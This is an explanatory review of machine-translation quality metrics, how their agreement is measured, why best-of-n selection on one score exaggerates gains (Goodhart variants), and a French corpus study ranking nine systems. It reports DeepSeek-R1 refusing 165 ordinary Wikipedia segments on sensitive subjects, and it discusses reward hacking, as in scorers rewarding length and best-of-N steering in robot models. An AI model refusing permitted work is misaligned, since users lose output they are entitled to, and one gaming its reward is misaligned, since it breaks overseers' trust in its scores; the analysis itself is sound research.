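# Agreement between automatic quality estimators and other proxy measures when a system is optimised against one

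## Quality estimators, structural measures and how their agreement is measured

Human ratings are the standard for evaluating machine translation, but collecting them takes money and time, so developers rely on automatic scores. These scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality people care about. Some proxies are neural networks trained on human ratings. Others only count features such as the words in a sentence or the levels of its parse tree. Text simplification and AI assistants also depend on proxies, but translation offers the fullest evidence because many metrics and people have scored the same outputs.

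Two proxies can disagree about a single sentence. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used two metrics to choose among a translation model's 100 candidates for the German sentence "Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970." A human translator had rendered it as "Green left the band three years after it was formed, in 1970." The top candidate under chrF++, which counts shared strings of characters and words, was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970", which is stiff but has the right year. The top candidate under COMET, a neural metric, was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which has the wrong year.

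The wrong year was not an isolated error. Across German–English translation in both directions, 4.6% of the numbers were genuine mismatches when chrF++ was used to choose the translations, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. Yet COMET had matched human ratings better than the older string-matching metrics in the evaluations of the time. These results raise the question of how far such proxies agree with one another and with people, and whether that agreement survives once developers select or train a system to score well on one of them. The answer determines how useful an automatic score remains for judging a system that has been tuned.

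### Learning to score from human ratings

Most of the public ratings come from the yearly campaigns of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose annotators score the outputs of many competing systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three protocols used there between 2015 and 2024. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error and its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point to the score and a major one adds 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower is better. In error span annotation (ESA), which WMT first used in 2024, expert annotators also mark errors and severities, but then give an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. MQM ratings exist for only seven language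 pairs, so DA still supplies most of the training data.

A quality estimator, or QE metric, predicts such a rating from the source sentence and its translation, without a human-made reference. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) submitted one such metric, CometKiwi, to the 2022 campaign. It starts from a multilingual encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages to turn words into vectors. The encoder takes the source and translation as one joined sequence, and each of its layers produces a vector for each token. The model averages the layers using learned weights, then keeps only the vector at the start of the sequence as a summary of the pair. A small two-layer network turns this vector into a score ŷ. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating.

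Rei and colleagues first trained their model on 657,000 rated translations from the WMT campaigns of 2017 to 2019, with reference translations as additional input. They then fine-tuned it on source and translation alone, using DA ratings and, for some versions, MQM ratings. Their DA entry combined six such models built on three different encoders. It clearly beat the other multilingual entries, but even as the best system of its year it fitted human ratings only loosely, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.572 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) improved the correlation by up to 10 points with a larger successor, described in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*.

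MetricX, Google's family of metrics, is trained in a similar way on a larger scale. The 2024 version is a fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, while MetricX-25 uses the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 instead. Training uses DA ratings first, then a mixture of DA and MQM. Juraska and colleagues also add synthetic bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real systems rarely produce such failures and the training data would otherwise contain few of them. The same trained model works with or without a reference. On English–German data from 2024, it ordered 55.45% of translation pairs as human raters did when it had the reference, and 54.83% without it.

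Some quality estimators don't need fine-tuning. In the "LLM-as-a-judge" approach, a developer prompts a general-purpose language model to list a translation's errors and then adds up the penalties. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this approach alongside learned metrics.

No learned score is guaranteed to be sensible outside the range of its training data. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave CometKiwi empty lines in place of English translations from German. The empty lines averaged 0.537 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.794 for a real system. In 8 of 550 cases, the empty line scored higher than the real translation. Such cases are rare in ordinary use, but a search for high-scoring outputs can find them far more often than chance would.

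### Metrics that need a reference

Reference-based metrics compare the output with a human translation. Lexical metrics compare the surface text. BLEU and chrF count overlapping sequences of words or characters, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Neural metrics such as BLEURT and COMET compare learned representations, so a synonym can lower the score less than an antonym does. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes the source, the output and the reference as input. An encoder turns the words of each text into vectors, a pooling step condenses these to one vector per text, and a final network predicts the human rating. Retraining the model without the reference gives the quality-estimation version.

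COMET reads the source, but its score depends far more on the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source, and it caused the larger drop in 99.54% of the examples. COMET and CometKiwi thus share a design but rely on different evidence, so there is no reason to expect them to fail on the same sentences.

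Gain and colleagues conclude that quality estimation should be the primary way to judge whether a translation keeps the meaning of its source, with the reference as supporting evidence. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which doesn't specify whose proposal it was. The translator who writes the reference may have to choose one reading, and a metric that relies on that reference will then penalise a translation that chooses a different, equally valid one.

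Human references have also fallen in rank against the systems they are used to evaluate. According to *REBEAL* (2026), they ranked first among all annotated translations in five of six language pairs in the WMT campaigns of 2022 and 2023. In the three campaigns of 2024, they came 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th (one campaign had two references). The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 18.6% to 86.7%, depending on the language pair. However, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that reference-based baselines still did better than large language models at scoring single segments. Even a flawed reference evidently carries information that current estimators do not recover from the source.

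When two metrics agree, part of the agreement may come from common ancestry:

| Metric | Compares the output with | Base model | Human ratings in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, TER | reference | none | none |
| COMET | source and reference | XLM-R | DA, MQM or post-editing effort |
| CometKiwi (2022) | source | InfoXLM, RemBERT, XLM-R | DA, MQM |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | mT5 | DA, MQM |
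| MetricX-25 | source, with or without reference | Gemma 3 | DA, MQM |

COMET and CometKiwi overlap in their base models. MetricX has a different base model but draws on the same annotation campaigns, and the DA data behind MetricX-25 covers all the years used for CometKiwi. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) found that a family of models that predict translation difficulty from the source alone correlated closely with COMET but only weakly with TER. Both the predictors and COMET derive from XLM-R and were probably trained on overlapping WMT ratings, so Marmonier and colleagues suspect that part of the correlation reflects this shared foundation. Agreement between COMET and TER would be stronger evidence because they share neither a base model nor training ratings.

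### Measures of form

Structural measures need neither a reference nor any human ratings. The simplest is sentence length in words. Others start from a dependency parse, which links every word to the word it depends on (its head) and the main verb to an artificial root. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, illustrate them with the German sentence "Es gibt drei Runden" ("There are three rounds"):

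| Position | Word | Head | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Es | gibt | 1 |
| 2 | gibt | root (position 0) | 2 |
| 3 | drei | Runden | 1 |
| 4 | Runden | gibt | 2 |

*Maximal tree depth* is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. Here the path runs from the root through "gibt" and "Runden" to "drei", so the depth is 3. *Mean dependency length* is the average distance between words and their heads. Here it is 6/4 = 1.5, or 4/3 = 1.33 if the link to the artificial root is left out. Papers differ on whether to count that link, which can make their figures incomparable. The *share of complex constructions* is the proportion of links longer than three positions, which is zero here. Wang and colleagues add a composite score, ½(L/α) + ½β, where L is the sentence length, α the number of heads and β the depth. With L = 4, α = 3 and β = 3, the score is 2.17.

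Wang and colleagues tested whether the four measures capture different things by computing how much of the variation in each the others account for (R², the squared correlation). They did this separately for each speaker role in collections of human conversations and of chats between people and language models. Depth and the share of long links correlated weakly in every group. In 9 of the 16 groups, at least four of the six pairs of measures were weakly related. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure can replace the rest.

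That conclusion holds better for some measures than for others. The composite score usually moved with depth because half of it is depth. The share of long links may be independent because it hardly responds to simplification, and so would not correlate much with measures that do. On a corpus of German sentences paired with simplified versions, the average depth of the 10,661 training pairs fell from 4.08 to 3.87 and the mean dependency length from 2.98 to 2.85, while the share of long links stayed at 0.372. The case for being both useful and distinct is stronger for depth and dependency length.

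Whether a higher value on a structural measure is better depends on the task. A higher COMET score is supposed to mean a better translation, whereas a greater tree depth means only a more deeply nested sentence. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), which tests language models on turning a text into simpler text in another language, counts shallower trees as an improvement. It reports an average depth of 5.56 for GPT-4o mini with a direct prompt and 4.73 with a prompt that puts translation before simplification. In the translation of a contract full of nested conditions, the same drop might mean that a condition is missing. The interpretation of readability formulas, which combine sentence length with word length, also depends on the task.

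### How a metric becomes a target

When developers use a metric only to grade finished work, its errors just make the grades less accurate. It becomes a target metric when they use it to decide which outputs a system gives or what the system learns. They commonly do this in four ways.

One of them leaves the translation model as it is and changes only how it picks its output. The usual baseline is greedy decoding: at each step the model adds the most probable next word, and no metric has any influence. In QE reranking, the system samples several translations, scores each with a quality estimator and keeps the highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does the same with a reference-based metric. Since no reference exists at this stage, the other samples take its place, and each candidate h receives its average similarity to them:

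score(h) = (1/|S|) · Σ u(h, s), summed over all samples s in S

Here u is the metric, and the candidate with the highest average is chosen. The idea is that a translation close to most of the plausible alternatives is probably safe. MBR decoding with COMET also selected the sentence about Green and 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich observe that in such cases most of the samples had the number right, but a mismatch in the number reduced the candidate's similarity to them too little to affect the choice. The method also requires a lot of computation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 samples per sentence, which means 128 scores for reranking but 16,384 comparisons for MBR decoding.

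Filtering acts earlier, on the training data. Developers score each source-translation pair in a large collection and keep only those that reach a threshold. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) chooses a separate estimator and threshold for each translation direction. A model trained on the remaining pairs gets no examples of the kinds of translation that the estimator underrates, even if its later use involves no metric.

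In preference tuning, a metric scores two translations of the same source, and training makes the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation is the best-known method. Reinforcement learning uses the score itself as the reward, so training strengthens whatever earned high scores. It is not limited to the best metric score in a pool of samples, as reranking is, because it changes which translations the model is likely to produce.

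Amrhein and Sennrich point out that researchers also optimise for a metric, more gradually, when they keep whichever design scores best on it. A developer who tunes a system on a metric and then reports that metric, or a closely related one, runs into metric interference.

### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If one measure ranks four outputs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, the measures agree on the order of four of the six pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and disagree on two (A–B and C–D). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means the measures agree on three pairs in four. Real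 scores contain ties, and variants such as tau-b, which Marmonier and colleagues use, adjust for them.

The value depends heavily on what one ranks. At the segment level the items are single outputs, usually a sentence or a short passage. At the system level, researchers first average each system's scores over a whole test set and then ask how many pairs of systems the metric puts in the same order as human raters. Zouhar and colleagues computed both for the 2022 version of COMET on data from 2023:

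| Direction | Segment level (tau) | System level (share of pairs in human order) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.274 | 88.5% |
| German to English | 0.296 | 90.1% |
| English to Chinese | 0.290 | 93.3% |
| Chinese to English | 0.153 | 71.7% |

A tau of 0.274 means that the two measures order roughly 64 pairs in 100 the same way, ignoring ties. A metric that is poor at identifying the better of two sentences can still be fair at identifying the better of two systems, because averaging over hundreds of segments cancels random errors, though not errors that all favour the same system.

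Segment-level figures also differ in what they measure. Marmonier and colleagues calculate tau within one system at a time, over 6,028 different source sentences, so a high value means that the metric's scores help identify which sentences the system translated badly. QE reranking is a narrower problem, because every candidate translates the same source and the differences between candidates are often slight. Much of a metric's correlation may come from separating hard sentences from easy ones, which does not help in choosing among 128 translations of one sentence.

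## Why choosing by one score pulls it away from the others

Suppose a system samples n translations of one sentence and keeps the one with the highest score on metric M. This raises M by construction. The effect on every other measure depends on that measure's correlation with M among the n candidates, and under simple assumptions it can be calculated with a single multiplication.

### The gain from the best of n

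Put each measure in standard units, so that over all the translations the system might produce for this sentence it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let X be any measure other than M, such as a second metric, a human rating or the depth of the parse tree. If M and X are jointly normal with correlation r, then

X = r·M + √(1 − r²)·e

where e has mean 0 and is independent of M. Choosing by M has no effect on e, which still averages 0 among the chosen translations. The average of X among them is therefore r times the average of M.

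The average of M is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written c(n). *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the maximum is

c(n) = n · ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with φ the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Evaluated numerically, it comes to 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.6 for 128. The growth is slow. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), c(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), which is 3.1 for 128 candidates, and going from 64 candidates to 128 adds only about 0.25.

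So M rises by c(n), and X changes by r·c(n). The correlations in this example are invented:

| Measure | Correlation with M | Average change, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| M itself | 1 | +2.60 |
| A related metric | 0.75 | +1.95 |
| Quality | 0.4 | +1.04 |
| A structural measure, such as tree depth | −0.2 | −0.52 |

Tree depth falls by half a standard deviation, even though the selection didn't target it. Quality rises on average, but by less than half as much as M. With these numbers, about 13% of sentences still get a translation worse than the average candidate, compared with 50% for a random pick. Comparisons between the table and experiments also depend on the zero point. Kovacs and colleagues, for instance, measure changes from greedy decoding, and a greedy translation may already be better than the average sample.

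Selection also weakens the agreement between measures. The chosen translations all have high values of M, with a standard deviation of about 0.42 instead of 1, and this narrower range lowers M's correlation with other measures. If every sentence follows the same distribution, the correlation between M and the related metric falls from 0.75 among all candidates to about 0.43 among the chosen ones, and the correlation between M and quality falls from 0.4 to 0.18, even though selection has raised quality. Low agreement on the outputs of a tuned system therefore does not prove that tuning made them worse.

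The r in the formula has to be the correlation among candidates for the same source. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), the language model GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation lay between prompts.

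Landesberg's data also allow a check of the formula. "Recovery" is the gain over a random pick as a share of the gain from perfect selection. Perfect selection gains c(n) and the judge gains r·c(n), so recovery should equal r, however many candidates there are. Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
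| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and the overall correlation always overestimates it. In the main run with GPT-5, recovery was 21.0%, below the 27% the formula implies. Ties may explain part of the gap, since the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. The reference scores are themselves proxies, so these results are evidence about the arithmetic of selection rather than about quality. The results also cover at most four candidates, far fewer than 128.

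### Shared error and independent error

Developers who have tuned a system on M often evaluate it with a second metric. Suppose that metric also has a correlation of 0.4 with quality. If its errors are independent of M's, the two metrics are correlated only through quality, and their correlation is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Choosing the best of 128 by M then raises the second metric by 0.16 × 2.6 = 0.42. This metric rises by an average of 0.4 for each unit of quality, so dividing 0.42 by 0.4 recovers the true quality gain of 1.04. A weak metric with independent errors gives a noisy estimate of the gain, but the estimate becomes accurate when averaged over enough sentences.

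With a correlation of 0.75 between the metrics, the same division gives 1.95/0.4 = 4.9, nearly five times the real gain. The excess arises because both metrics overrate the same translations, perhaps by scoring fluent wording too highly, and selecting by one metric picks out those translations. Averaging over more sentences does not remove this shared error, because it goes in the same direction in every sentence.

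Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, say that one metric can safely check another only if the two have no correlation beyond what their agreement with human judgement explains. They doubt that translation metrics meet this condition, because most have similar architectures and training data, and they report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. That figure alone doesn't establish shared error, because two metrics that each correlated at 0.87 with quality would correlate at about 0.75 with each other even if their errors were independent. Shared error is the part of the correlation above the product of the two metrics' correlations with quality, and estimating it requires human ratings of the kind of output in question. Errors can also run in opposite directions, so that the second metric understates the gain. This might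 happen with a lexical metric if the chosen translations were good but further from the wording of the reference.

The same condition limits metric ensembles, which combine several scores before choosing: they help to the extent that their members' errors differ.

### Rare candidates with very high scores

Under the assumptions so far, the expected gain in quality, r·c(n), is positive and grows with n as long as M and quality correlate positively. The gain in M is larger than the gain in quality, but choosing from more candidates still always gives better translations on average.

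A small change to the assumptions removes that guarantee. Suppose 0.5% of candidates are bad translations with a flaw that makes M score them higher than any ordinary translation. Choosing by M then selects a flawed candidate whenever at least one of the n draws has the flaw. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, which rises from 0.5% for a single draw to about 47% for 128 draws.

To see the effect on quality, let flawed candidates lie three standard deviations below the average translation, and keep the correlation of 0.4 among the ordinary ones:

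| Candidates | Chance of at least one flawed | Average quality without flaws | Average quality with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| 128 | 47.4% | 1.04 | −0.87 |

Choosing by M among 16 candidates improves the results, but choosing among 128 makes them worse than picking at random, even though M continues to rise. Ordinary statistics barely show the problem. If flawed candidates score 5 on M, including them lowers the correlation between M and quality over all candidates only from 0.40 to 0.30. A second metric would reveal the problem only if it did not share M's flaw.

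Real estimators have such weaknesses. For example, CometKiwi sometimes scored empty lines above real translations, though reranking could choose an empty line only if the translation system produced one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. If two metrics differ only in how the top fraction δ of their ranking relates to quality, the average quality of the top-scoring candidate out of n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. For a defect in the top 0.5%, that limit is 2% of the range with 4 candidates, 15% with 32 and 47% with 128. A trial with 32 candidates per sentence therefore cannot show that using 128 is safe.

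### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

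Several mechanisms can produce such a collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. The best-of-n calculation with normal scores is this case. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some noise.

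The *extremal* variant occurs when selection reaches proxy values where the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. One cause is a proxy fitted on too narrow a range of cases. Another is a real change beyond some threshold, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for. The rare-flaw calculation is an example of this variant, because M is informative over the ordinary range but every candidate above that range is bad. Quality estimators are vulnerable because their training data seldom include outputs chosen for a high score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

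Reranking can produce both of these variants because they require only selection among existing outputs. The *causal* variant requires an intervention. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, two school tests have correlated results, and a teacher raises both scores by training pupils in test-taking. Any remaining correlation then depends on other factors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned scorer may come to give longer answers higher scores because of their length, and optimising against it then yields longer answers that are no better.

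In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that its results might not extend to systems that can.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional variant under Goodhart's law, because it does not seem to be what the original law was about and any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection is reasonable for reranking. When scores are normally distributed, reranking changes which translations are examined but not the relation between M and quality across all candidates. However, anyone who uses M to measure progress will still see an exaggerated gain, whether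 or not the effect is called Goodhart's law.

### When scores are not normal

Real scores depart from the normal model because they have ceilings and ties. Also, 128 samples of a short sentence may contain many duplicates, which reduces the effective number of candidates. MBR decoding chooses the sample with the highest average similarity to the other samples. The same metric computed against a human reference is therefore a different measure, and its correlation with the MBR score is below 1.

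*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the metric's error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the error varies less than the goal, the goal keeps rising as the required proxy score rises, but its correlation with the proxy among the remaining cases approaches zero. They also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest where the goal is smallest, so that optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

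Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit and the score's errors do not depend on quality. If the errors are normal, average quality keeps rising towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, it levels off below the limit. With still heavier tails, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and average quality falls back to that of a random pick. It can fall below that level only if the errors depend on quality, as in the rare-flaw example. Even normal errors are enough for this if their spread is greatest for bad outputs.

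Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same thing for answers that are either right or wrong. Let right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers the wider spread. Small samples then favour right answers and large ones favour wrong answers. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

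n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it is about 260. A developer would need to know both spreads precisely to tell whether 128 candidates are too many. Yano and colleagues propose estimating them from the scores alone, by fitting two normal curves and taking the one with the higher mean to be the right answers, an assumption that a sufficiently bad metric would violate.

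Gui and colleagues provide fairly reassuring evidence about how often selection does harm in practice. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned scorer, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-ranked eighth of responses was worse than the average response. One scorer's choices were best with 2 candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32, while three others already did harm with 2. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a statistic designed for the top of the ranking at identifying when limiting the number of candidates would help. So a metric's ordinary agreement with quality helps predict how it behaves under selection, at least for pools of this size.

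Choosing partly at random, instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, offers some protection. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the system drew one of 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. The benefit was modest, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

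Selection can only return outputs the system already produces, a limit that training does not have. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the score reachable by best-of-n grows only as a power of log n. Best-of-n therefore avoids the severe failures that can occur when developers train a model on such scores, even if they penalise departures from its original outputs.

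## Nine French translations of each sentence: rankings before any optimisation

The French study by Marmonier and colleagues provides a baseline for judging how selection affects the agreement between proxies, because it shows how well they agree without it. The study compares nine machine translations of the same English sentences. Each system or prompt produced one translation per sentence, and none was selected using a quality metric.

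### The corpus and its reference

The translations are a by-product of an earlier project, described in *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025). The project produced French versions of 6,193 English segments from Wikipedia, mostly single sentences, as a starting point for later translation into the regional languages of France. A professional translation would have cost around €50,000, so two native French speakers corrected machine output instead.

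Four of the nine translations came from dedicated translation models that work sentence by sentence: OPUS-MT, MADLAD-400-3B, and two versions of NLLB, with 3.3 billion and 600 million parameters. Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose language model, produced another four. For one of these, it translated each segment separately, with up to five earlier segments as context. For the other three, it translated whole documents, first without guidelines, then with them, and then with both the guidelines and the French Wikipedia article on the subject. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, produced the ninth, also translating whole documents.

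For each segment, the editors saw all nine candidates on one screen, labelled by system and sorted by CometKiwi score. They picked one and corrected it to produce a single French reference, researching terminology in subjects from Gothic architecture to nanotechnology. DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate 165 segments on sensitive subjects, so the main analysis covers the remaining 6,028.

Marmonier and colleagues use COMET and TER, both computed against this reference, as their standards of quality. TER is the number of edits needed to make a translation match the reference, per 100 words of the reference. Since the reference is itself corrected machine output, TER approximates how much work an editor would have to do.

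### Predicting difficulty from the English sentence

A difficulty predictor tries to identify, from the source alone, which sentences are harder to translate. Marmonier and colleagues tested twelve predictors, including five readability formulas, sentence length and the height of the dependency tree. Two others were Sentinel models, neural networks trained to predict the human rating of a translation without access to the translation. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel models as a check on evaluation methods. A metric that lacks essential information should do badly, so a high score suggests that the evaluation rewards something other than translation quality.

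Kendall's tau, calculated separately for each of the nine sets of translations, came out as follows:

| Measured on the English source | Tau with TER | Tau with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel models | −0.05 to −0.16 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| Segment length | almost none | −0.26 to −0.33 |
| Tree height | almost none | −0.17 to −0.24 |

The opposite signs for the Sentinel models are expected, because a high TER means a poor translation. The difference in strength is more surprising. Ignoring ties, the longer of two sentences has the lower COMET score in about 65% of cases, but length has almost no relation to how much an editor has to revise per 100 words.

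Tree height is measured on the English sentence, so all nine French translations share the same value. It can help predict which sentences will be difficult to translate, but it cannot rank the translations of a given sentence. These figures also don't show whether a French translation with a shallower tree is better or worse. Tree height may predict difficulty little better than length alone, since longer sentences usually have deeper trees. The study reports each correlation separately, so the two effects cannot be distinguished.

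Marmonier and colleagues suggest that COMET learned to associate length with low quality. A long sentence has more room for error, so human raters tend to score its translation lower, and a model trained on those scores may learn to penalise length itself. TER divides by length, so it doesn't penalise long sentences in this way. One wrong word in ten and two in twenty both give a TER of 10, but a rater who counts errors would penalise the longer sentence twice as much. Some of the correlation between length and COMET could therefore reflect how people rate translations rather than a fault in the metric.

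Human ratings partly support this. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, used ESA ratings from the 2024 WMT campaign and also computed correlations within one system at a time. With signs set so that positive values mean correct predictions, tau was 0.121 for text length, 0.080 for tree height and 0.182 for the best Sentinel model. People therefore rate translations of longer sentences somewhat lower, and the predictors rank in the same order as with COMET, but all the correlations are much weaker.

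Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of the difference. Proietti and colleagues also calculated the tau of an ideal predictor that gives each source text the average human rating of all its translations into the target language. It was only 0.301, about the lowest value that the Sentinel models reached with COMET in the French study. COMET scores are thus easier to predict from the source than human ratings are. The base model and training data that COMET shares with the Sentinel models may also contribute to the difference, and so may a learned penalty for length. Only controlled tests can isolate that penalty. In those by Zhang and colleagues, quality estimators predicted more errors in longer translations even when the translations contained none.

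### Ranking the nine translations

The other main test in the French study concerns the translations themselves. The next table combines its results with those of the corpus paper, in which Marmonier and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-24, used without a reference:

| System | TER (lower is better) | COMET | Average CometKiwi rank | MetricX-24 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.44 | 0.9219 | 4.27 | 2.22 |
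| Llama 4, segment by segment | 26.09 | 0.8982 | 4.35 | 2.25 |
| MADLAD-400-3B | 26.66 | 0.8956 | 4.13 | 2.24 |
| Llama 4, document, no guidelines | 26.68 | 0.8954 | 4.12 | 2.32 |
| Llama 4, document | 26.73 | 0.8949 | 4.18 | 2.33 |
| Llama 4, document with Wikipedia | 27.27 | 0.8917 | 4.44 | 2.45 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 27.73 | 0.8934 | 4.12 | 2.23 |
| OPUS-MT | 31.80 | 0.8730 | 5.47 | 2.71 |
| NLLB-600M | 32.75 | 0.8779 | 5.24 | 2.55 |

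DeepSeek-R1 is clearly the best system by both TER and COMET, but it comes fifth by average CometKiwi rank. NLLB-3.3B, which is seventh by TER, ties for first by CometKiwi rank. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that the editors often overrode CometKiwi's ranking, even though the interface put the translations it ranked highest at the top.

DeepSeek-R1's fifth place under CometKiwi makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The top five average ranks lie within 0.15 of one another, and CometKiwi ranked DeepSeek-R1 first more often than any other system, in 23.5% of segments. The CometKiwi ranks also cover all 6,193 segments, including the 165 that DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate. If it came last in all of those, excluding them would improve its average rank to about 4.14, practically level with the leaders. The refusals had an even larger effect on the MetricX-24 ranking, where DeepSeek-R1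 was eighth with them included and first without them.

Even on the segments that DeepSeek-R1 did translate, its MetricX-24 scores did not differ significantly from those of NLLB-3.3B, MADLAD-400-3B or the segment-by-segment version of Llama 4. Its TER, however, implies that its output needed less than half as much editing as theirs. Either both quality estimators fail to detect most of DeepSeek-R1's advantage, or comparison with the reference translation overstates it.

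### The advantage of being the starting point

A reference made by correcting one candidate will resemble that candidate more than an independent translation would. This favours whichever system the editors started from, and they often chose DeepSeek-R1. The editing logs in the corpus paper show that they accepted its translation unchanged for 2,503 segments, or 40% of the corpus. The larger NLLB model, MADLAD and the Llama 4 versions each accounted for only 7–9%.

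When the editors accept a translation unchanged, it becomes the reference and its TER is zero. Excluding these cases raises DeepSeek-R1's average TER from 12.44 to about 21. That is still below the figures for the other systems, but many of the remaining references probably also began as DeepSeek-R1 output.

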